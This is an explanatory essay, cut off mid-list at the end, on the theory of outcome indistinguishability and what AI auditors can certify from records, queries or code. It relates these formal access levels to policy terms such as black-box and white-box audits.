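# What AI Auditors Can Certify with Records, Queries or Code: Black-Box and White-Box Audits and the Theory of Indistinguishability

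## Auditors as tests, and the kinds of access they can have

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against criteria fixed in advance. Regulators, hired firms, academics and journalists audit systems ranging from tools for scoring job applicants to the large models behind chatbots. What they can find out depends a good deal on their access. One auditor gets a spreadsheet of past decisions, another a login to the live system, and another the program itself. Evaluators, companies and lawmakers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Outcome indistinguishability (OI), a theory from computer science, is relevant to this dispute. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) treats the auditor as a test with limited computing power and works out what such a test can detect under different kinds of access.

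### A medical board and its files

In their example, a medical board audits a program that estimates a patient's chance of surviving five years under a given treatment. The program is a *predictor*: it takes a patient's file and returns a number between 0 and 1. The board compares it with *Nature*, the name in this literature for whatever process produces the outcomes. The definitions work the same way whether that process is random or biology fully determines who survives.

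The board receives old files, each ending with a five-year outcome, survived or died. The outcome is either what really happened or one that a computer simulated from the program's predicted probability of survival. If the program gives a patient a probability of 0.7, the computer writes "survived" with probability 0.7 and "died" otherwise. The patients are real in both cases. The board does not know which kind of file it has, and it uses some rule to accept or reject the file. Such a rule is a *distinguisher*. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it accepts files with real outcomes and how often it accepts files with simulated ones. If no rule that the board is able to use has more than a negligible advantage, the board cannot tell the simulated outcomes from real ones.

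Dwork and colleagues then vary what else the board gets to see, in four levels.

Under *no-access*, the auditor sees only the file and the outcome, so the program affects the test only through the simulated outcomes. Suppose the board suspects that the program overestimates older patients' chances of survival. Its rule is to accept a file if the patient is over seventy and survived. If patients over seventy make up 20% of all patients, 30% of them survive, and the program gives them an average survival chance of 50%, the rule accepts 6% of the real files and 10% of the simulated ones, an advantage of 0.04.

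*Sample access* adds the program's prediction for the patient to the file, which exposes errors that averages hide. Suppose a program predicts a 0.9 chance of survival for half the patients and 0.1 for the other half, by a scheme unrelated to their health, when every patient's true chance is 0.5. Half of the real files and half of the simulated ones then record survival, so a board that cannot see the predictions or work out which patients got which number cannot tell the two kinds of file apart. With sample access, the board can accept whenever the prediction is 0.9 and the patient survived, which happens in 25% of the real files and 45% of the simulated ones.

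With *query access*, called oracle access in the theory, the board may also run the program on patients it chooses, including invented ones. For example, it can rerun the program on the woman in the file after making her ten years younger or changing her hospital. Dwork and colleagues prove, under assumptions about which computations are hard, that query access permits stronger tests than records do.

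*Code access* gives the board the full description of the program, which it can analyse as well as run. For a neural network, that means the architecture and the weights, the numbers set by training.

Each level of access includes the ones before it. A board that sees the prediction can ignore it, a board that can make queries can ask for the prediction, and a board with the code can run it to answer its own queries, provided its computing limit grows with the size of the program.

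### The definition

Write i for a patient, p(i) for the program's probability of survival and p*(i) for Nature's. Write o* for the real outcome and õ for the simulated one. A predictor p satisfies outcome indistinguishability, for a class of distinguishers and a limit ε, if every distinguisher A in the class obeys

|Pr[A(i, o*; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε

The first probability is how often A accepts (outputs 1) when the file contains the real outcome, and the second is how often it accepts when the outcome is simulated. The patients come from the same population in both cases, so any gap between the probabilities comes only from the outcomes. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so a rule that accepts real files less often than simulated ones counts as much as one that accepts them more often by the same amount.

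The p after the semicolon stands for the board's access. At the first level, that slot is empty. At the second, it holds the single number p(i). At the third, it holds a way to look up the prediction for any patient, and at the fourth, it holds the program's text.

The right-hand side is ε, the limit on the advantage. The over-seventies rule had an advantage of 0.04, so the program passes that rule if the limit is 0.05 and fails it if the limit is 0.01. The 0.04 is the group's share of all patients times the average error within the group, 0.2 × 0.2. Detecting errors in small groups therefore requires a small ε. At a limit of 0.01, the program cannot fail a rule of this kind for a group that makes up 1% of patients, however wrong its predictions for them are.

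The definition concerns a single file, but Dwork and colleagues also define a version in which the distinguisher receives many files at once, which is closer to what a real board does. A difference too small to detect in one file can show up across thousands, so a board with a full archive has reason to insist on a smaller ε for each file.

A distinguisher's "accept" does not mean approval, because OI depends only on whether the two acceptance rates match. Dwork and colleagues contrast this with the tests in the older literature on forecasting, where a forecaster wants to pass and a higher pass rate is better. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of a program that predicts reoffending. One of its measures was the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, regardless of what the people went on to do. A predictor can satisfy OI perfectly and still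 show a large gap on that measure, because the recorded outcomes differ between the groups. OI measures how faithful predictions are to outcomes, not whether the outcomes were just or whether anyone should use the program.

### What a pass leaves open

A program can pass and still be wrong about every patient. Dwork and colleagues imagine that Nature assigns probability 1 to half the population and 0 to the other half, and that no efficient computation can tell the two halves apart. In the board's case, each file would contain the information that determines the patient's outcome, but in a form that no feasible computation could decode. A program that answers ½ for everyone then satisfies OI against every efficient test. It is off by one half for each patient, and no board with realistic computing power will notice. Dwork and colleagues state that p need not be close to p*, and that it is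 possible to learn an incorrect model that efficient inspection cannot detect.

If a program passed every possible test, its predictions would have to be close to Nature's. Let S be the set of patients whom the program underrates, and let the board accept the survivors in S. The advantage of this rule is the program's average shortfall, counted over the whole population. A second rule, for the patients whom the program overrates, has the average excess as its advantage. If both advantages are below ε, the program's average error is at most 2ε. But the board cannot run these rules without knowing which patients the program underrates or overrates, and that requires p*, which it does not have. So a guarantee always covers only a specified class of tests. A program may satisfy OI against every rule based on age, sex and tumour size but fail against a rule that combines forty blood values.

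What the files contain also limits an audit. A distinguisher has access only to the information in a patient's file, which can identify the person uniquely without including what decides the outcome. Dwork and colleagues note that a genome identifies nearly everyone but doesn't determine whether a person can repay a loan. If hospitals start to record something new, a program that passed on the old files may fail on files that include it. Dwork and colleagues propose continuing to correct the existing predictor, using the new information and a larger class of tests.

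### The policy vocabulary

Policy writing about AI has its own levels of access, borrowed from software testing and security. Several later papers build on the version in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With *black-box access*, the auditor designs inputs, submits them and studies the outputs. *Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the inner workings, for instance the activations (the values a network computes while producing its answer) or the probabilities from which it samples its output. *White-box access* is full access to the weights, activations and gradients (which measure how the output would shift under small changes), plus the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further. The paper adds a "de facto" white-box category for auditors who may run any process on the system but may not copy its parameters. *Outside-the-box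 access* covers information about how the system was made and is used, such as training data, documentation, source code and the developer's own test results.

| Formal level | What the auditor receives | Nearest policy term |
|---|---|---|
| No-access | Cases and real outcomes | None in common use |
| Sample access | The same, with the prediction for each case | None of its own; often "black-box" |
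| Query access | The same, with answers to inputs of the auditor's choosing | Black-box |
| None | A partial view of the model's internals | Grey-box |
| Code access | Cases, outcomes and the full description of the program | White-box |
| None | Training data, documentation, internal results, staff | Outside-the-box |

The terms are used less consistently than the rows suggest, especially "black-box". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines black-box access as observing a system's behaviour "on queries of the auditor's choice", but later also applies the term to an auditor who observes the ratings that a hiring algorithm assigns to applicants. An auditor who only observes doesn't choose the queries, and so has at most the second formal level of access.

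Zaccour and colleagues also apply the word to audits from records. One of their cases is the 2016 investigation by the newsroom ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained individual scores and data on what later happened to the people scored. This is almost exactly sample access, which doesn't let an auditor query COMPAS to see how it would have scored a defendant with one fact changed. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, say the investigation also had access to the model and its training data, which would put it well above black-box on their own scale.

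In another of Zaccour and colleagues' cases, the auditor had less access than the lowest level of the formal ladder. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only tables of right and wrong decisions by gender. Such tables give the results of a few second-level tests that someone else has already chosen and run.

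"Grey-box" has at least three meanings. Casper and colleagues use it for partial access to a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which is about investigations after an incident, uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of a system's actions, but not to the model's internals. In the paper's example, a financial firm's rented AI assistant has begun to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can trace every exchange but cannot inspect the model. Formally, the firm's logs are close to sample access, once someone adds what happened to the clients.

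Hartmann and colleagues, who adapt an earlier ladder of access levels, use "grey-box" to mean that the auditor has the actual outcomes. They place this two steps above "black-box" access, in which the auditor queries the model with artificial data. The formal order is the reverse, since the auditor has real outcomes from the first level and can query the model from the third. The difference matters in practice because an evaluator who can use a chatbot, but has no record of what followed from its answers, cannot calculate the first probability in the definition, however many questions they ask.

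Sometimes nobody has the outcomes an auditor would need. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. As Cen and Alur explain, the auditor must use historical data under the city's rules, and may use test data only where there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. The required figures are selection rates, scores and ratios between groups. None of them depends on whether a candidate would have done the job well, which nobody can know for candidates who were not hired. The auditor therefore has predictions without outcomes, a combination that none of the four levels includes.

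Higher on the policy ladder, the theory and policy differ over what counts as an output. In the theory, a predictor answers every query with a probability. A chatbot returns a single sampled text, and policy writers treat access to the probabilities behind it as grey-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that with those probabilities evaluators can estimate a model's performance directly instead of sampling it repeatedly. Query access in the theory therefore includes something that the policy ladder places above black-box access.

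In other respects their black-box category is broader. It can include snapshots of the model from different points in training, and "helpful-only" versions that were never trained to be harmless. Formally, these are different predictors from the one on sale, and what an auditor learns about one of them does not carry over to the others without further argument. The boundaries also differ between papers, even two that share Stephen Casper as an author. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues allowed fine-tuning only with de facto white-box access or higher.

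White-box access corresponds most closely to code access. Whoever holds a network's architecture and weights can compute its activations and gradients and can fine-tune a copy, given enough hardware. The term "source code" is misleading here, though. Casper and colleagues classify source code as outside-the-box access, which makes sense for a neural network because the code without the weights does not determine a particular predictor. Cen and Alur similarly observe that two models with the same "model skeleton" can behave very differently.

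The remaining kind, outside-the-box access, has no place in the theory. A distinguisher receives cases, outcomes and some view of the predictor, but not the training data or a conversation with the engineer who filtered it. Yet much of what policy writers want from audits is access of this kind. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include a company's governance records, its allocation of computing power and interviews with its staff, since they want auditors to assess the company as well as its models. Charnock and colleagues likewise treat information about the model as an axis separate from access to it, and add the length of the evaluation as another. Time does have a counterpart in the theory, in the class of tests rather than the level of access, because an auditor with a month can run tests that an auditor with a week cannot.

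We therefore learn little from an audit's label about what the auditor could have established, and we have to consider each claim separately. The claim that the survival program is right on average for patients over seventy concerns cases and outcomes. The claim that it would give a patient the same number at another hospital concerns inputs that may not appear in any archive, and the claim that it contains no special rule for one file in a billion concerns the program's text. Certifying any of these claims means establishing it with a stated error, against a stated class of tests and under stated assumptions. The question is which claims an auditor can certify at each level of access, and which cannot be certified however long the auditor works.

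## Theory: what records of predictions and outcomes can certify

Past cases are usually the easiest material for an auditor to obtain, and the two lower levels of outcome indistinguishability describe audits that use nothing else. Leaving the access slot in the general definition empty gives *no-access OI*, in which every test A in the class obeys

|Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε

Putting the patient's prediction in that slot gives *sample-access OI*:

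|Pr[A(i, o*, p(i)) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ, p(i)) = 1]| ≤ ε

A "test" here can be any rule, which makes both conditions hard to picture. Dwork and colleagues prove that each condition is nearly equivalent to a requirement from algorithmic fairness research that concerns only groups of people and the averages within them.

### Tests and groups

Take a list of groups, which may overlap: patients over seventy, women, women over seventy with large tumours. A predictor is *multi-accurate* if it is right on average in every listed group. For each group S and a tolerance α, this means

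|E[p*(i) | i ∈ S] − E[p(i) | i ∈ S]| ≤ α

where E[… | i ∈ S] is the average over the members of S. A predictor is *multicalibrated* if it is right on average in every listed group at every predicted value. Among the members of S who receive the prediction v, the average true probability must be close to v:

|E[p*(i) | i ∈ S, p(i) = v] − v| ≤ α

The definition exempts values that very few members of S receive, because a limited set of records could not settle them.

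*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to address programs that are accurate for a community as a whole but inaccurate for groups within it. A lender that assigns every member of a poor community the community's average repayment rate is perfectly calibrated on that community, but still turns away members who would have repaid. Checking calibration separately on those members exposes the error, provided that some rule can identify them from their files.

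Each group S defines a test that accepts a file if the patient belongs to S and survived. As with the over-seventies rule, the test's advantage is the group's share of patients times the average error in the group. So if every listed group makes up at least a share γ of the population, no-access OI with the limit ε = αγ guarantees multi-accuracy with tolerance α.

Each test defines two groups of patients. The first contains those whose files the test would accept if they recorded survival, and the second contains those whose files it would accept if they recorded death. Every file records one of these outcomes, so if the program is right on average to within ε/2 in both groups, the test's advantage is at most ε. Deciding who is in each group takes about as much computing as running the test, so simple tests give simple groups.

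Sample access works the same way once the predictions are rounded to a fixed number of values, m. The test for a group S and a value v accepts if the patient belongs to S, received the prediction v and survived. The conversion requires a smaller ε because each group is now divided by predicted value. For a tolerance of 0.1, groups of at least 10% of patients and ten predicted values, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires a limit of ε = α²γ/m = 0.0001. For multi-accuracy with the same tolerance and groups, a limit of 0.01 is enough.

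A milder version of the earlier program shows that a program can be multi-accurate without being multicalibrated. Every patient's true chance of survival is again 0.5, but the program predicts 0.2 for half of them and 0.8 for the rest, where the earlier one predicted 0.1 or 0.9. The only listed group is the set of all patients. The average prediction is 0.5, so the program is multi-accurate, and the test "the patient survived" accepts half of the real files and half of the simulated ones. The test "the patient survived and the prediction was 0.8" accepts 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the real files and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the simulated ones, an advantage of 0.15. The program is not multicalibrated, because patients with a prediction of 0.8 survive at a rate of 0.5.

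If the program had given 0.8 to everyone at one hospital and 0.2 to everyone at another, a board that couldn't see the predictions could have found the same error by listing the hospitals as groups. Dwork and colleagues mention the opposite extreme, a program that assigns each patient 0 or 1 by a fixed random scheme. This program is multi-accurate for every list of reasonably simple groups, even though its predictions express complete certainty and contain no information about the patients' outcomes.

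### Auditing and repairing

A failed test also contains instructions for a repair. Dwork and colleagues use this to build predictors that pass, with an algorithm that alternates between auditing and updating:

1. Start with any predictor, for instance one that gives every patient ½.
2. For each test A in the class, find the signed advantage Δ, which is the rate at which A accepts real files minus the rate at which it accepts files simulated from the current predictor.
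3. If no Δ is larger than ε in absolute value, stop. The current predictor satisfies OI.
4. Otherwise pick a failing test. Let d(i) be 1 if the test accepts patient i's file only with survival, −1 if it accepts the file only with death, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference. Add (Δ/2) × d(i) to each patient's prediction, cut off anything below 0 or above 1, and return to step 2.

In the example, the test for the value 0.8 has Δ = 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15. The update lowers the prediction for that half of the patients by 0.075, to 0.725. The same kind of test for the value 0.725 has an advantage of about 0.11, so the algorithm updates the prediction again. With a limit of 0.05, it makes four updates for each half and stops with predictions of about 0.41 and 0.59. These predictions are still wrong for every patient, by an amount that the limit allows.

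The algorithm always stops, and the proof uses the average squared error, φ = E[(p*(i) − p(i))²]. Nobody can calculate φ, because nobody knows p*, but the proof only needs to show that it falls. For a single patient, the test accepts a real file with probability p*(i)A(i,1) + (1 − p*(i))A(i,0), where 1 stands for survival and 0 for death. For a simulated file, p(i) replaces p*(i). Subtracting one from the other and averaging over patients gives

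Δ = E[(p*(i) − p(i)) × d(i)]

So a test with a large advantage points in a direction in which the predictions are wrong. Moving them by (Δ/2) × d(i) lowers φ by

Δ × E[(p*(i) − p(i)) × d(i)] − (Δ²/4) × E[d(i)²]

The first term equals Δ², and the second is at most Δ²/4, so φ falls by at least 3Δ²/4, which is more than 3ε²/4. Cutting predictions off at 0 and 1 cannot raise φ, because the true probabilities also lie between 0 and 1. Since φ starts at no more than 1 and cannot become negative, there are at most 4/(3ε²) updates, or O(1/ε²), which means at most 533 when ε is 0.05. In the example, the first update takes φ from 0.09 to about 0.07.

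### What it costs to pass

The bound on the number of updates also limits how complicated a passing program has to be. Dwork and colleagues measure complexity by the number of gates, or elementary logical operations, in a circuit. If each test has at most s gates, computing d(i) for an update takes at most 2s, because it uses two copies of the failing test, one given survival as input and the other death. The update also needs some arithmetic, which they assume takes at most s gates. If the test uses the current prediction, a wire can carry it over from the circuit built so far. Each update therefore adds at most 3s gates, and O(1/ε²) updates give a predictor of size O(s/ε²).

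This bound doesn't depend on Nature or on the number of tests. Survival might depend on biology that no computer could simulate, and the board might have a billion tests, but some program not much larger than 1/ε² times the size of a single test would still pass them all. The bound holds for both kinds of record audit. If auditors can query the program, it may have to be far larger to pass.

This is a problem for auditors because a program that is wrong about Nature can pass, like the one that answers ½ for everyone. The size bound also implies that a passing program can be simple even when Nature is not, since it can be built from the tests themselves. A developer who knows the class of tests in advance can run the algorithm to produce a program that passes.

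But a developer who prepares for the audit this way ends up with a better program, at least for the population in the records, so this is not quite the same as cheating. Every update brings the predictions closer to the truth on average, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can make an existing predictor multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy.

A pass can also be more useful than a good accuracy score if the auditor chose the tests well. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, discuss a self-driving car that has to recognise obstructions on the road. Even with an overall error of only 1%, the car could make all its errors on parked vehicles and none on leaves. They argue that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 can be preferable to one with both at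 about 0.1, because the tests can focus on the dangerous cases. I think this is the best argument for record audits, but it leaves most of the responsibility with whoever writes the list of tests.

### How many records an audit needs

The definitions use exact probabilities, but a board has a finite archive and must estimate them. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the risk that an average over n independent records is far from its true value. For one test, the chance that the observed acceptance rate is off by more than t is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²). For K tests, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most K times as large. To keep it below β, it is enough to have

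n ≥ ln(2K/β) / (2t²)

With 1,000 tests, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is ln(40,000)/0.005, or about 2,120 records. A million tests would need about 3,500, because the number of records grows only with the logarithm of K. Reducing the error to 0.01 has a much larger effect, raising the number for 1,000 tests to about 53,000.

The 2,120 records are enough to estimate how often each test accepts real outcomes. An advantage, however, is the difference between two rates. If the board estimates both rates from the same records, the quantity it averages can range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Because this range is twice as wide, Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many records, about 8,480. With an estimation error of 0.05, a board that measures no advantage above 0.05 can certify that no test's advantage exceeds 0.10.

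An auditor needs a much larger archive to study small groups. About 530 records per group are enough to estimate the survival rate to within 0.1 in each of 1,000 groups. But if a group contains only one in a thousand patients, the archive must hold around 530,000 patients to include 530 from that group.

All these figures hold only if the board fixed its tests before looking at the records. If it notices in the archive that left-handed smokers did badly and then tests that group on the same archive, the formula no longer applies. The audit-and-update algorithm always faces this problem, because each round's tests depend on earlier results. Dwork and colleagues' simplest remedy is to use a fresh set of records for each round, which raises the total number of records to the order of log(K/(βε))/ε⁴. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reuse records with techniques from differential privacy,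 which add noise so that no single record influences the results much.

Later work tightened the bounds on how many records are needed to build a predictor that passes, rather than to check an existing one. Hu and colleagues replaced the logarithm of the number of tests with the *fat-shattering dimension* of the class of tests, which measures how many cases the tests can separate in every possible pattern by a set margin. The bound can therefore be finite even when the class is infinite, and a matching lower bound shows that this dimension is the right measure when nothing is assumed about Nature.

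*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) showed that about ε⁻³ records are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration with error ε, up to logarithmic factors. The error here is the sum of the miscalibration over all predicted values in the worst group. By the same measure, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needed about ε⁻⁷ records. At an error of 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, the original algorithm needed 1.3 billion records, while 8,000 are sufficient.

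Ordinary calibration, with no groups, needs only about ε⁻² samples, where ε is the permitted error, because a program can be calibrated by giving everyone the overall average. A fixed number of groups doesn't change the exponent, since the program can use the average in each combination of groups. More samples are needed when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, even very slowly, because the program may then have to resolve much finer differences between people.

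Predictions that are more than a single probability require even more records. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) found exponents of 4 and 5 for examples in which estimating one quantity depends on first estimating one or two others. If a case can end in many ways, as with a program that chooses among fifty diagnoses, the bounds in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. They grow only polynomially for a weaker version of multicalibration that restricts how the tests may use the predictions.

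### Searching for a test that fails

The number of records in the formula grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, but the auditor also has to run the tests. Suppose each file lists 200 yes-or-no risk factors, and the board wants to check groups of the form "patients with at least ten of these twenty". There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose the twenty. By the same formula, about 13,300 records would be enough to estimate the acceptance rates of all the tests at once, but running the tests at a billion per second would take about fifty billion years.

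Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that finding a failing group, if there is one, without checking every group is as hard as a well-known problem called *weak agnostic learning*. In that problem, a learner gets labelled examples and is guaranteed that some rule in a given class matches the labels noticeably better than chance. It has to find a rule, not necessarily from that class, that does at least somewhat better than chance. In an audit, the labels are the program's errors, and a rule that predicts where the program's predictions are too high or too low identifies a failing group. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) tightened the link by showing that an efficient method for either problem gives an efficient method for the other, with nearly the same error.

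This is a problem for auditors, because agnostic learning is hard even for simple rules. "At least ten of these twenty" is a *halfspace*, a rule that adds up weighted attributes and compares the total with a threshold. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, proved that no efficient method learns halfspaces agnostically if certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) cites earlier work showing that even doing slightly better than chance is intractable if nothing is known about how the attributes are distributed.

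A newer result covers decision trees, the flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that are often described as the most readable kind of model. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) shows that no polynomial-time method can learn trees over N attributes with at most N endpoints from examples, even slightly better than by guessing. The result assumes that learning with errors (LWE), the task of telling linear equations with small random errors from pure noise, is sufficiently hard.

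Suppose a small decision tree determines exactly who survives, and the program predicts ½ for everyone. The program would fail a test that contains the tree. But any failing test that the board found would predict survival better than guessing, and by Vardi's theorem no efficient search can find one in every such case. The fastest known method takes time of the order of N raised to a multiple of log N, which grows much more slowly than exponential time but soon becomes impractical.

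These hardness results depend on lattice assumptions, not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the logic problem 3SAT. AI systems refuted that conjecture in October 2026, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing it with an older, weaker one. There has also been recent alarm about the lattice assumptions. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports on four papers that Anthropic released at the end of November. One describes a quantum attack on lattice-based encryption that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three support the encryption's security.

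The theorems concern the worst case. Real patients may be much easier to audit than the populations in the proofs, and an auditor with ordinary learning software may well find a failing group. But the auditor cannot treat an unsuccessful search as proof that no such group exists. From records, an auditor can certify performance on the tests it ran, and on any larger class of tests for which an efficient learner is known to work.

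Testing whether a program treats a particular group badly is much easier than finding such a group. If a patients' organisation names a group it believes the program treats badly, the board has only one test to run, and about 740 fresh records are enough to estimate the test's acceptance rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Outsiders who can name a group to test can therefore add a lot to a record audit, even without access of their own.

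### What no archive contains

The board cannot certify some properties with any number of records or any amount of computing power, most obviously those that concern cases that never occurred. Every probability in the definitions is an average over patients from the population that produced the archive. If two programs agree on all of those patients, every record test gives the same result for both, even if they disagree about everyone else. One of them could assign a survival chance of zero to any patient on a combination of drugs that no one has yet taken, and the board could not detect this from its records.

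A change in the mix of patients causes a similar problem, because a certificate that is correct for the archive may not hold for a different population. An error of 0.5 in a group that makes up 1% of the archive gives an advantage of only 0.005, which goes unnoticed at a limit of 0.01. In a hospital where the same group makes up 30% of patients, the advantage is 0.15.

Causal questions, such as whether a patient would have received the same number at another hospital, also concern cases that never occurred. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration, their own approach, depends only on the joint pattern of attributes, predictions and outcomes, and that discrimination can operate through causal relationships this pattern does not reveal.

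Records are also insufficient for checking properties that depend on how predictions for different cases compare. Doctors may be confident that, all else equal, a more advanced tumour never improves a patient's chances. To check whether the program's predictions agree, the board needs two predictions for each patient, one at the recorded stage and one at an earlier stage. An archive has both only if it contains two patients who are identical except for the stage of their tumours, which almost never happens with 200 attributes per file.

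Averages over groups are no substitute, because patients with advanced tumours might be younger in this archive and really survive more often. If the program violates the rule for some patients, its predictions must be wrong somewhere, and in principle a record test could pick out those patients and compare their outcomes with their predictions. But to pick them out, the test would have to compute the program's prediction for each patient's counterpart, which may take as much computing as the program itself. An auditor with query access can get that prediction with a single query. Dwork and colleagues attribute the additional power of query access to queries of this kind, which the auditor chooses after seeing the case.

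## Theory: what the right to ask questions adds

An auditor with query access holds a file and can also look up the program's prediction for anyone else, real or invented. Write Aᵖ for a test A that may run the program p while it works. *Query-access OI* holds if every such test in the class obeys

|Pr[Aᵖ(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[Aᵖ(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε

The file contains the patient and the outcome but not the prediction, because a test that needs p(i) can get it with one query. A query test's power is measured by its size s, in gates, and the number q of queries it makes for each file.

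The rule that a more advanced tumour should never improve a patient's chances gives a simple example. Let the board accept a file if the patient survived and the program rates her chances higher at her recorded stage than at an earlier one. The board can check whether the program breaks the rule for her with two queries, one at each stage. Suppose the program breaks it for 10% of patients and gives those patients an average survival chance of 0.6, but only 40% of them survive. The board then accepts 4% of the real files and 6% of the simulated ones, an advantage of 0.02.

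Queries also help to relate an audit of many files to an audit of one. Suppose a board receives m files, either all with real outcomes or all with simulated ones, and can tell the two batches apart with advantage ε. Dwork and colleagues show that it can then tell single files apart with advantage at least ε/m. Replacing the real outcomes in a batch with simulated ones, one at a time, changes the board's acceptance rate by ε over m steps, or by ε/m in an average step. To test a single new file, the board can pick a step at random, put the file in the position that changes at that step, and fill the other positions from its archive. Some of those positions need simulated outcomes, so the board has to run the program on those patients. If the advantage on single files is at most 0.00005, the advantage on batches of 1,000 files is therefore at most 0.05.

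### Questions asked before the case arrives

Most of the extra power disappears if the auditor must finish asking questions before the cases arrive. Dwork and colleagues consider an auditor with unlimited computing time that can run the program as often as it likes, but loses access once it writes a summary of at most t bits. The auditor then judges each patient's file using only the file, the program's prediction and the summary. They call this a "lunchtime" audit, after attacks in cryptography in which an intruder uses a machine while its owner is away. They prove that a lunchtime auditor is no stronger than one with sample access.

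The proof uses the fact that a summary of t bits can take only 2^t values. Each lunchtime test therefore yields 2^t record tests, each with one possible summary built in. None is larger than the original, and one contains the summary that the auditor would have written. If the lunchtime test distinguishes real outcomes from simulated ones, that record test does so with the same advantage. A program that passes all the record tests therefore passes the lunchtime audit. If the auditor doesn't see the prediction for the patient in the file, a lunchtime audit is no stronger than a no-access audit.

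A class of tests like this is *non-uniform*, meaning that one of the tests contains the right summary but nobody has to explain how to find it. The result therefore concerns what a program must satisfy to pass, not how hard the auditor has to work. With 1,000 lunchtime tests and a ten-bit summary, there are about a million record tests, and estimating their acceptance rates takes about 3,500 records instead of 2,120, by the formula from the record audit. With a 1,000-bit summary, it takes about 141,000. An archive that large may well exist, but nobody can run 2^1000 tests, whereas an auditor who has already queried the program knows which ones to run.

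Evaluators often write a fixed set of questions before seeing any particular case and condense the answers into a few scores. The proposition suggests that adding such scores to an archive will do little to expose predictions that don't match outcomes, because a rich enough set of record tests would expose them too. This holds however ingenious the questions are, and even if later ones build on earlier answers, as long as the questioning ends before the case arrives and the summary is short. A summary that listed every prediction would be as good as continued access, but if each file has 200 yes-or-no attributes, that list would have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ entries.

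A battery is still useful for claims about the program alone, which the proposition does not cover. With 1,000 pairs of files that differ only in the hospital, an auditor can estimate directly how often changing the hospital changes the program's answer. But the auditor cannot use a battery to compare one patient's outcome with the program's answers about related patients, because that requires having the file and the login at the same time.

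### The size of a program that passes

Some program of size O(s/ε²) passes every record test of size s. When tests can also query the program, Dwork and colleagues let its current version answer the queries in each round of the audit-and-update algorithm, because the algorithm uses the tests to build the program and so has no finished version to query. The proof that every update reduces the error works for any kind of test, so the algorithm still stops after O(1/ε²) updates.

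The updates themselves become much larger. A record test can reuse the one prediction that the circuit has already computed, but a query test needs predictions for other patients, and the circuit must contain a separate copy of the current program for each of them. Each update still runs the failing test twice and adds the result to the existing prediction. The current program therefore appears 2q + 1 times in the new one. If S(t) is the program's size after t updates, and the arithmetic takes at most s gates, then

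S(t+1) ≤ 2(s + q × S(t)) + S(t) + s = 3s + (2q + 1) × S(t)

The starting program, which predicts ½ for everyone, has at most s gates. Applying the inequality T times gives

S(T) ≤ 3s × ((2q + 1)^(T+1) − 1) / (2q)

With T = O(1/ε²), this is s × q^(O(1/ε²)). The table shows the largest size, in gates, that the two bounds allow for tests of 1,000 gates.

| Updates | Record tests | Tests with ten queries |
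|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 507,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10,650,000 |
| 10 | 31,000 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |

A limit of 0.05 allows 533 updates. After that many, the bound is 1.6 million gates for record tests and a number with more than 700 digits for tests with ten queries.

Like the bound for record tests, the bound for query tests doesn't depend on Nature. But it is an upper bound based on one way of building a program, so it doesn't show that passing query tests can require a large program. Dwork and colleagues show this, under assumptions about which computations are hard, by constructing a population for which every small program fails. If small programs could always pass, query access would add little to records.

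### A ladder of harder problems

In this population the "patients" are computational problems. Dwork and colleagues take a list of yes-or-no problems f₁, f₂, …, fₘ, each harder than the one before, which form the rungs of a ladder. A file names a rung j and a problem x on that rung, and the real outcome is the correct answer, fⱼ(x). Each rung accounts for 1/m of the files. The list must have three properties:

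- The computing time that a rung requires increases as one goes up the ladder.
- Anyone who can get answers on rung j − 1 can quickly work out an answer on rung j.
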